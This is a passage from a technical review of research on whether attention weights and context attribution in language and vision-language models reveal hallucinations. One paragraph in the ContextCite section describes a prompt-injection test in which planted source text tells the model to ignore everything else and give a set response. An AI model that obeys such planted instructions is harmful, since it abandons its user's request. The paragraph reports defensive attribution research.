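In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) found no such pattern in LaViDa-LLaDA, a diffusion model like the text models that Hemmat and colleagues studied. LaViDa-LLaDA fills in each response over 128 steps. Atabuzzaman and Thomas measured attention from each answer token to 718 image patches in layers 8, 16 and 24.

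The average attention entropy was 4.41 for hallucinated tokens and 4.40 for real ones, with no consistent pattern. The average attention weight per image patch was 0.0005 for both, and the highest weight was no more informative. The results were similar whether the researchers averaged over all steps or looked only at the step when the model fixed the token.

An average weight of 0.0005 over 718 patches means that the image received about 0.36 of the attention. Without rescaling, the entropy of these weights could not exceed about 2.7 nats. The reported entropy is higher, so it must have been calculated after rescaling the attention over the image. This test therefore separates how widely attention is spread from how much the image receives better than the test by Li and colleagues does.

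The step at which a model fixed a token was more useful than the average spread of its attention. In 500 COCO descriptions, LaViDa-LLaDA and its sister model LaViDa-Dream fixed hallucinated objects an average of 22 to 26 steps later than real ones. Using the step to detect hallucinated objects gave AUROCs of 0.699 and 0.667. In one description of a living room, LaViDa-LLaDA fixed "sofa" at step 19 but the hallucinated "vase" and "clock" at steps 126 and 127. The model evidently processed these hallucinated objects differently in some way that the average spread of attention did not capture.

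The null result has limits. Atabuzzaman and Thomas do not report how many tokens they compared in the attention comparison, and the tokens they name in it come from a single description. They also suggest that averaging attention over all patches may be too coarse. Equal averages could hide opposite patterns in different tokens.

### Fixation and misreading

In *Beyond Attention Imbalance*, Lu, Suo and colleagues (2026) describe hallucinations in which attention is focused. They asked LLaVA-1.5 questions from POPE, overlaid the attention weights from layer 16 on the pictures, and found two patterns.

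In localized fixation, attention settles on a connected region that has little to do with the question. Lu and colleagues distinguish this from an attention sink, which is usually a few isolated patches. In what they call perceptual-semantic dissociation, the model attends to the right place but misreads what is there. When they asked about a bench and about a chair, the model attended to the bench's location both times. They conclude that the model could find the region but could not make out the details that distinguish a bench from a chair.

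These examples do not show how common each pattern is, and Lu and colleagues designed some of the questions in their further examples to bring the patterns out. But even a few genuine cases show that focused attention does not guarantee support.

Measures of spread would miss both patterns. Attention on one large connected region gives a low dispersion score whether or not the region contains the object, and SAE is also low if the region belongs to one class. Comparing the region's class label with the word would detect fixation, and might detect the bench that the model mistook for a chair. But in that case, as with text, the second model could check the answer without the attention weights.

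Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a token can attend to a compact region without matching it in meaning, so they added a second measure, the similarity between the model's internal representation of the word and its representations of the best-matching patches. This raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.92 for LLaVA, from 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen and from 0.90 to 0.94 for InternVL. The gains suggest that some hallucinated objects had compact attention but matched nothing in the picture.

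The two accounts also lead to opposite remedies. Lu and colleagues try to make the model attend to more of the picture, while Song and colleagues try to make it attend to less.

### Heavy attention on summary tokens

*OPERA* (2023), an earlier method for reducing hallucination in image descriptions, also associates hallucination with concentrated attention. It reports that hallucination often occurs with "knowledge aggregation patterns", in which later tokens attend heavily to a few earlier tokens that act as summaries. Each summary token appears as a bright column in a plot of the attention weights. The method scores the columns in a window of recent tokens and uses the highest score.

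The column pattern forms only after several more tokens have attended to the summary token, and by then the hallucination may already have occurred. This is why OPERA can return to the summary token and generate the continuation again.

Length could explain part of the association. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) notes that the columns appear more often in longer contexts, and longer descriptions also contain more hallucinations. In tests by Song and colleagues, 21.3% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions contained a hallucinated object when limited to 64 tokens, and 46.9% did when limited to 128.

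OPERA had mixed results in the same tests. With beam search, the decoding method that OPERA modifies, 52.1% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions contained a hallucinated object, and with OPERA the share fell to 48.5%. For the 13B model, it rose from 49.7% to 52.6%.

OPERA's finding is compatible with diffuse attention to the image, because a token can put most of its attention on a summary token and spread the rest evenly over the image.

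### Coherent and fragmented regions

*When Looking Is Not Enough* uses a measure that depends on the patches' relative positions, a two-dimensional relative of the filters that Qi and colleagues applied to text. For each patch, the method adds the attention weights of the four adjacent patches and subtracts four times the patch's own weight. It then squares these results, sums them, and takes the square root to get the Laplacian energy, which it averages over heads. The energy is low when neighbouring patches have similar weights.

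The table shows the energy for four constructed patterns on a 24 by 24 grid, each with all its attention on the image.

| Attention pattern | Entropy (nats) | Laplacian energy |
|---|---|---|
| All on one patch | 0 | 4.47 |
| Even over one 6 by 6 block | 3.58 | 0.21 |
| Even over 36 widely separated patches | 3.58 | 0.75 |
| Even over all 576 patches | 6.36 | 0.02 |

The block and the separated patches have the same entropy, but the separated patches have more than three times the energy. This difference matters because an object usually occupies a connected area. But energy is lowest when attention is completely even and highest when attention is on a single patch. Low energy therefore means smooth attention, which may or may not be focused, and a small real object can have much higher energy than a large one.

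The paper supports its measure with a proof that splitting a compact region into *K* pieces raises the squared energy by a factor of roughly √*K*. For example, dividing the 6 by 6 block into four separate 3 by 3 blocks raises it by a factor of 2.3. Another theorem models hallucinated attention as a baseline plus random variation, and shows that the variation increases the expected energy. This does not show that hallucinated attention has more energy than attention to a real object, because the baseline is uninformative and nearly even, and so starts with much lower energy.

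The experiments compare layers within one answer and do not compare supported words with unsupported ones. In one case, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. Energy peaked at a middle layer, where "yes" was already becoming more likely, and was lowest at a deeper layer, where "no" briefly became the leading answer. Attention to the image was highest at the layer that produced the wrong answer, so the model had not simply ignored the picture.

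Across a set of hallucinated answers, the layer with the lowest energy favoured the correct answer in 43% of cases, compared with 7.7% for the layer with the most image attention. The questions were yes-or-no, so random guessing would be right about half the time. The 43% may show only that the low-energy layer had not yet settled on the final answer.

The method also uses energy to choose a layer whose word scores it subtracts from the model's final scores. This lowered the average of LLaVA-1.5's two CHAIR rates from 32.7 to 26.2. Choosing the layer by entropy gave 28.8, and choosing it by the amount of image attention gave 30.4. Energy, which measures spatial structure, was therefore the best of the three criteria for choosing a layer, but this does not establish that attention is more fragmented for hallucinated objects.

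### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the main tests of attention to images.

| Study | Models | Layers | Treatment of sinks | Unit | Attention during hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL-2.5 | All | Removes small regions | Connected patches | More diffuse |
| Song and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | Middle | No separate step | Object class | More diffuse |
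| Li and colleagues | Mainly LLaVA-1.5 | Layer by layer | No separate step | Patch | More diffuse |
| Atabuzzaman and Thomas | LaViDa-LLaDA | 8, 16, 24 | No separate step | Patch | No difference |
| Lu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | 16 | Distinguishes sinks from fixation | Region | Focused in some cases |
| *When Looking Is Not Enough* | LLaVA-1.5 | 8 to 29 | No separate step | Adjacent patches | Compares layers only |

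The choice of layer probably explains little of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues and Song and colleagues found clear differences in a range that includes layer 16, but Atabuzzaman and Thomas found none at that layer, and Lu and colleagues found hallucinations with focused attention.

Sinks could hide part of a difference. If a sink takes half of the image attention for every word, a 2-nat difference in the entropy of the rest shrinks to 1 nat, but it would not normally shrink to 0.01. Measuring patches instead of objects adds noise, because attention to a large real object looks diffuse. But Li and colleagues found a difference using patches too.

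The type of model is a more likely reason for the null result, because a token in LaViDa-LLaDA can also attend to later words and may take information about the picture from them instead of from the patches. A small sample is an equally plausible reason. Running the same patch measure on LLaVA-1.5 and LaViDa-LLaDA, with the same photographs and enough labelled objects, would help to decide between the two.

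Hallucinated objects can include the focused cases that Lu and colleagues describe and still have more diffuse attention on average. If 30% of hallucinated objects had attention as focused as that of real objects, entropy would still have an AUROC of 0.85, by the formula used for the brewery cases.

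## Whether attention weights show the evidence a model used

The usual argument for the claim starts from the premise that attention weights show which evidence the model used.

### Weights and value vectors

An attention head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a large weight on a short vector contributes little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the head's output for position *i* as

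$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where *f*(*xⱼ*) is the value vector of position *j* after the head's last linear step. They measure each position's contribution by the length, or norm, of the whole product α*ᵢⱼ* *f*(*xⱼ*). The constructed example below has a head that attends to two tokens in the brewery passage.

| Token | Weight | Vector | Weight × vector | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
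| Full stop | 0.8 | (0.1, 0) | (0.08, 0) | 0.08 |
| "1923" | 0.2 | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 |

The full stop has four times the weight of "1923" but less than a tenth of its contribution. Both the weights and the contributions are concentrated, but on different tokens. Correcting for vector length can also change the spread. For example, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on vectors of lengths 1 and 9 give equal contributions.

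Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT, an early transformer from Google, using 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. The separator token that marks the end of a paragraph received very large weights but contributed little. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Large weights were therefore most misleading for separators and punctuation. For ordinary tokens, weight and vector length were nearly unrelated, so correcting for vector length adds information but does not systematically cancel the weights.

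They also tested a German-to-English translation system by checking whether the source word with the largest weight was the right counterpart of a translated word. For the word the decoder had just written, the alignment error rate in the best layer was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with the corrected measure. For the word it was about to write, the best-layer rates were 47.7% and 41.4%. A hallucination detector needs the evidence for the next word, but the clearest peaks pointed to the source of the word just written.

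Ogasa and Arase tried the correction on RAGTruth and found that it made little difference to hallucination detection. With corrected weights, their detector's F1 score fell by 0.7 points on question answering and 0.1 on business descriptions, and rose by 1.8 on summaries. But they left the first token of the prompt out of their features. That token is the usual attention sink, where the correction would probably matter most.

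Vector length is also an incomplete measure of contribution because it ignores direction. If a head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each contribution has a length of 0.5, but they cancel and the output is zero. Even a large contribution may have no effect on later layers.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention is not explanation, which started a long dispute. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) describes the two main experiments in their paper. In one, Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with other measures of importance, such as gradients, which show how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. In the other, they searched for different attention weights that left the model's prediction almost unchanged.

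The attention weights and the gradients did not necessarily agree, but *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) notes that this result came from a simple recurrent network. Disagreement also does not show which measure is wrong. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that a gradient can mislead in much the same way as a weight, because it ignores the size of the input.

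The search for other weights is more relevant to the claim. Suppose a classifier attends to "brilliant" and "moving" in a film review, and their values are 2.0 and 2.1 on a scale of positive feeling. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an output of 2.01, and even weights give 2.05. The prediction hardly changes, although the entropy of the weights rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats. When several positions carry the same information, attention can become much more or less spread out over them while the output stays the same.

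Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace detached the attention scores from the parameters that compute them. The search could choose any weights for each text, whether or not a trained model would produce them. Finding alternative weights also does not show that the original weights had no role. In the film review, "brilliant" supplied most of the output under the original weights. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) summarizes Wiegreffe and Pinter's position as the view that attention is an explanation but not the only one.

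Also in 2019, Serrano and Smith tested the weights by removing tokens in order of importance and recording how soon the classifier's decision changed, according to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021). A ranking that combined attention weights with their gradients predicted the important words better than the weights alone, so the weights carried some information about what mattered but were not the best guide.

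### Evidence the model attends to but does not use

Even a head that attends to the right evidence may not determine the answer, because other parts of the model also affect the answer. Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward network, which processes one position at a time and appears to store facts learned in training. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) try to distinguish between what a model copies from its source and what these networks add.

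Their external context score measures copying. For each head, it averages the model's final-layer representations of the 10% of source tokens with the largest attention weights, then takes the cosine similarity between that average and the current token's representation. The score depends on which tokens are in the top 10%, but not on how the head divides its attention among them. A head with 0.9 of its weight on one token can therefore get the same score as a head that spreads its attention evenly over the same top 10%.

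The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's next-word probabilities. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities computed from the model's internal state before the network and those computed after it. If the network changes the probability of "1923" from 0.7 to 0.2 and that of "1951" from 0.3 to 0.8, the score is 0.13 nats. The reverse change would give the same score, so the score does not show whether the network's addition was harmful or helpful.

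In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average external context score for sound responses in RAGTruth than for hallucinated ones. The parametric knowledge score was higher for hallucinated responses, especially in the later layers. It was also lower for sound responses the model could have given without the documents, which is slightly surprising for a measure of stored knowledge. However, a network makes little change if earlier layers already predict the right word.

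Sun and colleagues then checked whether hallucinating models had attended to the wrong place. They divided each source into passages and chose the one with the highest average attention while the model wrote the hallucinated words. They used GPT-4o to judge whether that passage could show that the response conflicted with the source. The passage could do so in 77.5% of cases, so they concluded that the model had usually attended to the right evidence and then lost the information.

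This result parallels the image model that attended to the right object but misinterpreted it. But the percentage is hard to interpret because Sun and colleagues give no figure for sound responses or for randomly chosen passages, and a long passage could often contain the relevant fact by chance. The finding also covers only where attention falls, not how widely it is spread.

### How well ReDeEP detects hallucination

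ReDeEP combines the two scores and flags a response when the knowledge score is high and the context score is low. On RAGTruth, the better of its two versions had an AUROC of 0.746 for LLaMA-2-7B, 0.824 for LLaMA-2-13B and 0.752 for LLaMA-3-8B. These were the best results in the comparison, by 0.02 to 0.04.

The scores were much lower when Qi and colleagues used ReDeEP to detect individual hallucinated tokens. Averaged over the RAGTruth tasks and HalluRAG, the AUROC was 0.564 for LLaMA-2-7B, 0.611 for LLaMA-2-13B and 0.633 for Mistral-7B. On business descriptions with LLaMA-2-7B, it was 0.396, so ReDeEP tended to rate hallucinated tokens as less likely to be hallucinated than other tokens.

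Finding a hallucinated word is harder than finding a response that contains one, but differences between tasks may also have helped ReDeEP in the original test. Ogasa and Arase's counts for the RAGTruth test set, which cover responses from all six models, show hallucination in 64% of business descriptions but only 18% of answers and 23% of summaries. A detector that simply flagged every business description would have an AUROC of 0.72 on the three tasks combined:

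$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{579}{943} - \frac{321}{1757}\right) = 0.72$$

The first fraction is the share of hallucinated responses that are business descriptions, and the second is the share of sound responses that are business descriptions. Sun and colleagues report a single AUROC for RAGTruth. If that figure combines the tasks, part of ReDeEP's performance could come from recognising the type of text. Separate results for each task would show whether it does.

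### Removing parts of the source

A more direct test of whether a model used a sentence is to remove it and see whether the output becomes less likely. For example, if removing a sentence lowers the probability of a statement from 0.60 to 0.03, the statement's log probability falls by 3.0. *AttriBoT* (2024) calls this leave-one-out attribution and notes that it takes extra computation, because the model has to process the text once in full and once more for each part removed.

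Leave-one-out attribution fails when evidence is redundant. Suppose two sentences both give the brewery's founding year, and the model writes "1923" with probability 0.9 if at least one of them is present and 0.1 if neither is. Removing either sentence alone leaves that probability at 0.9, so both get a score of zero although the model depends on them.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce both problems by removing random sets of sentences. Their method works as follows:

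1. Keep or remove each sentence at random, and record the probability of the model's original statement.
2. Repeat this with other random sets, typically 32 or more.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability, after a logit transformation, from which sentences are present.
4. Use each sentence's coefficient as its attribution score.

In the example with two redundant sentences, each sentence adds 0.8 to the probability if the other is absent and nothing if the other is present. Without the logit transformation, a linear fit would therefore give each a score of 0.4. In a real example with 98 sentences, 32 random sets were enough for an accurate fit, while leave-one-out needs 99 runs.

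The ContextCite paper averages attention across all heads and layers, adds it up for each sentence, and compares the totals with the effects of removing sentences. Attention did nearly as well as the ContextCite method for Llama-3-8B, but poorly for Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. The same attention measure can therefore identify the evidence in one model and miss it in another.

The problem may lie in the averaging. In a follow-up, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn a coefficient for each head. Their method, AT2, scores part *i* of the source as

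$$\text{score}_i = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_{h,i}$$

where *a*₍h,i₎ is the attention that head *h* gives to that part, averaged over the tokens of the statement, and θ*ₕ* is the head's coefficient. They fitted the coefficients on 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new statement takes less time than one run.

AT2 predicted the effects of removing parts of the source about as well as methods that perform those removals for every new example. This held even in Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. AT2 also worked nearly as well with coefficients from a general set of instructions as with coefficients from the task itself. So attention weights can show which parts of the source influenced a statement, as long as they come from the right heads.

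The choice of head matters. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about an American football report by listing field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaging all the heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. An entropy score averaged over all heads would include the same irrelevant heads.

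AT2's success does not show that attention reveals whether a statement depends on the source at all. The researchers fitted and tested the method by correlation within each example, and correlation ignores the overall size of the scores. If removing each of three source sentences in turn lowers the log probability of one statement by 3, 2 and 1, and that of another by 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the same attention scores could correlate perfectly with both. A hallucination detector needs to distinguish the first statement, which depends heavily on the source, from the second, which barely does.

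### The spread of attribution

The phrase "focused and consistent evidence attribution" in the claim suggests measuring how spread out the removal effects themselves are. A search found no study that measures this separately for supported and unsupported text.

ContextCite reports that, for summaries and answers from Llama-3-8B, removing a source sentence rarely changed the probability of a given statement by a factor of two or more, and few sentences had this effect even in long sources. This supports the premise that generated text depends on few parts of the source, at least at the level of sentences. But the analysis combines supported and unsupported statements, so it does not show whether they differ in how many sentences they depend on.

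Some unsupported statements are also likely to have focused attribution. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which finds the sources that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds the sources that support it. If the model misreads the sentence about the brewery's move and writes "founded in 1951", removing that sentence should make the error much less likely. Contributive attribution would then focus sharply on a sentence that does not support the statement.

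ContextCite's tests with planted instructions come close to this case. The researchers added instructions to the source for the model to ignore everything else and give a particular response. When the attack worked, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential part of the source more than 95% of the time. It correctly identified the cause of the response, but this was little evidence that the response was true.

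*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a calculation that researchers could adapt to measure spread. The calculation sets negative leave-one-out effects to zero and divides each remaining effect by their total, so the resulting shares sum to 1. If the source has *k* parts, those with a share of at least 1/*k* count as support from the context, and the others count as covered by the model's stored knowledge.

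The entropy of these shares would measure how focused the attribution is, but dividing by the total hides the size of the effects. If removing one sentence lowers the log probability by 0.001 and removing any other has no effect, that sentence gets a share of 1. The attribution then looks focused even though the model barely used the source. The rule would also count this sentence as support, because at least one share always reaches 1/*k* if any effect is positive. A good test would therefore report the total effect as well as how it is spread across sentences.

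Some researchers have proposed the same idea using gradients instead of removal. *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (2023) suggests that a model answering "Berlin" should focus on "Germany" in the question, and that attribution entropy should be high when it hallucinates. The attribution here is over the words of the question, since there is no source text. *DioR* (2025) labels an even distribution "hallucination" and a concentrated one "non-hallucination", then shows that their entropies are log *n* and nearly 0. These values follow from the definition of entropy and do not show that hallucinated answers have even distributions.

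The evidence from translation is mixed. Tang and colleagues found that the influence of source tokens was more spread out in hallucinated translations. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) found nearly the opposite when it induced hallucinations by altering the source sentence. The hallucinated translations relied on a small proportion of the source tokens, especially those at the start of the sentence, and the source tokens' contributions changed less from one generation step to the next. The paper measured these contributions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces them from the output back through each layer to the input.

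The two studies used different attribution methods and different kinds of hallucination, so either difference could explain the conflict. Applying both methods to the same translations would show which one does. Relevance propagation also separated hallucinated from sound translations better than attention did, which suggests that attention weights miss part of the signal.

The share of attribution that goes to the supplied text may be more informative than how widely attribution is spread. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) reports that hallucinated fragments have a larger share of their attribution on what the model has just written, while sound fragments have more on the supplied text. This resembles the idea behind the lookback ratio.

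### Changing attention during generation

If focused attention predicts which text is supported, it may help detect hallucination even if it has no effect on the output. The claim that more focused attention causes text to be supported is stronger, and only an experiment that changes attention can test it.

Sun and colleagues made attention less focused in the 32 heads that most resembled copying heads. They replaced the scores of these heads with random numbers from a standard normal distribution and applied softmax. The resulting attention is almost even. For *n* positions, the sum of the exponentials is about *n* × *e*^0.5, and the weighted average score is about 1, so the entropy is

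$$H \approx \log n + 0.5 - 1 = \log n - 0.5$$

With random scores over 1,000 positions, attention has an entropy of 6.4 nats, against a maximum of 6.9. Giving copying heads random scores made sound responses less likely, and the effect was much larger than for other heads in the same layers. This is good evidence that copying heads help to produce supported text. But random scores also move attention away from the right tokens, so responses could have become worse because attention moved, not because it spread out. The experiment also measured the probability of sound responses, not how often the model hallucinated.

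Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing*, tried to reduce hallucination by directing attention to the source. Their method, GAME, adds a bias to the attention scores before softmax:

$$\alpha = \text{softmax}(s + \eta\, b)$$

Here *b* is the bias for each position and η is its strength. If *b* is 1 for every source token and 0 for the rest, the edit raises the total attention on the source without changing the relative weights within it. With η at 1, a head's attention on the source would rise from 0.30 to 0.54. This kind of edit cannot test whether focusing on part of the source helps.

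The researchers preferred a bias of 1/*i* for the *i*-th token, to counteract the tendency of attention to fade with distance. The tenth token gets a tenth of the first token's bias, so most of the change falls on the first few tokens, which often include an attention sink and may not contain the evidence.

With GAME, the model writes eight tokens at a time. A classifier trained on lookback ratios scores each piece, and if the score is too low, the model rewrites the piece with edited attention. The edit raises attention to the context in some heads and lowers it in others, depending on what the classifier has learned. The table shows the share of Llama-2-7B's summaries of 1,000 XSum news articles that GPT-4o judged free of hallucination.

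| Method | Share without hallucination |
|---|---|
| No editing | 0.490 |
| The same edit in every head | 0.539 |
| Direction chosen for each head | 0.590 |
| Selecting among samples, no editing | 0.583 |

Choosing a direction for each head doubled the gain, so sending more attention to the context in every head was not the best policy. Chuang and colleagues' method, shown in the last row, chooses continuations by their lookback score. It did almost as well without changing attention, but took about seven times as long. GAME also selects text with a classifier, so its gain does not come from editing alone.

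GPT-4o labelled the classifier's training data and also judged the final summaries, so both methods could partly be learning its preferences. The other gains were small. For Phi-3-mini on XSum, the share rose from 0.504 to 0.523, an increase of less than one standard error for two independent samples of 1,000.

Too strong an edit also damaged the text, since attention to the source is useful only if the heads can still perform their other functions. When Wang and colleagues applied the bias to every head throughout, ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, rose from 0.240 to 0.242 at a strength of 1 but fell to 0.083 at a strength of 5.

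Other interventions change a head's output without changing its attention weights. When ReDeEP's score is high, Sun and colleagues' correction method amplifies the copying heads and weakens the feed-forward networks. Comparisons judged by GPT-4o suggested that this reduced hallucination to some extent. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* switched off heads in five models that receive both images and text. Switching off the heads that pushed a model towards the false answer reduced hallucination, and switching off those that pushed it away increased hallucination. Switching off random heads made little difference. These results show that particular heads affect hallucination, but not that more focused attention in those heads would reduce it.

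In image models, spreading information more widely may even reduce hallucination. *Beyond Dominant Patches* (2026) measured the entropy of the "credit" a model gives to parts of an image, and found that low entropy went with more hallucination in all seven models tested. Its method redistributes credit away from the dominant patches, and reduced the hallucination rate by 4.6 to 6.0 percentage points. Starting from random patches instead still reduced it by 2.6 to 3.4 points, so more than half of the benefit did not depend on finding the dominant ones.

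A cleaner test would concentrate a head's attention within the source without changing the total the source receives. Researchers could square the head's weights on the source and rescale them to their original total. If the head gave 0.6 of its attention to "1923" and 0.4 to "1951", the weights would become about 0.69 and 0.31. But if the head already favoured "1951", the wrong date, the same edit would shift more attention to it.
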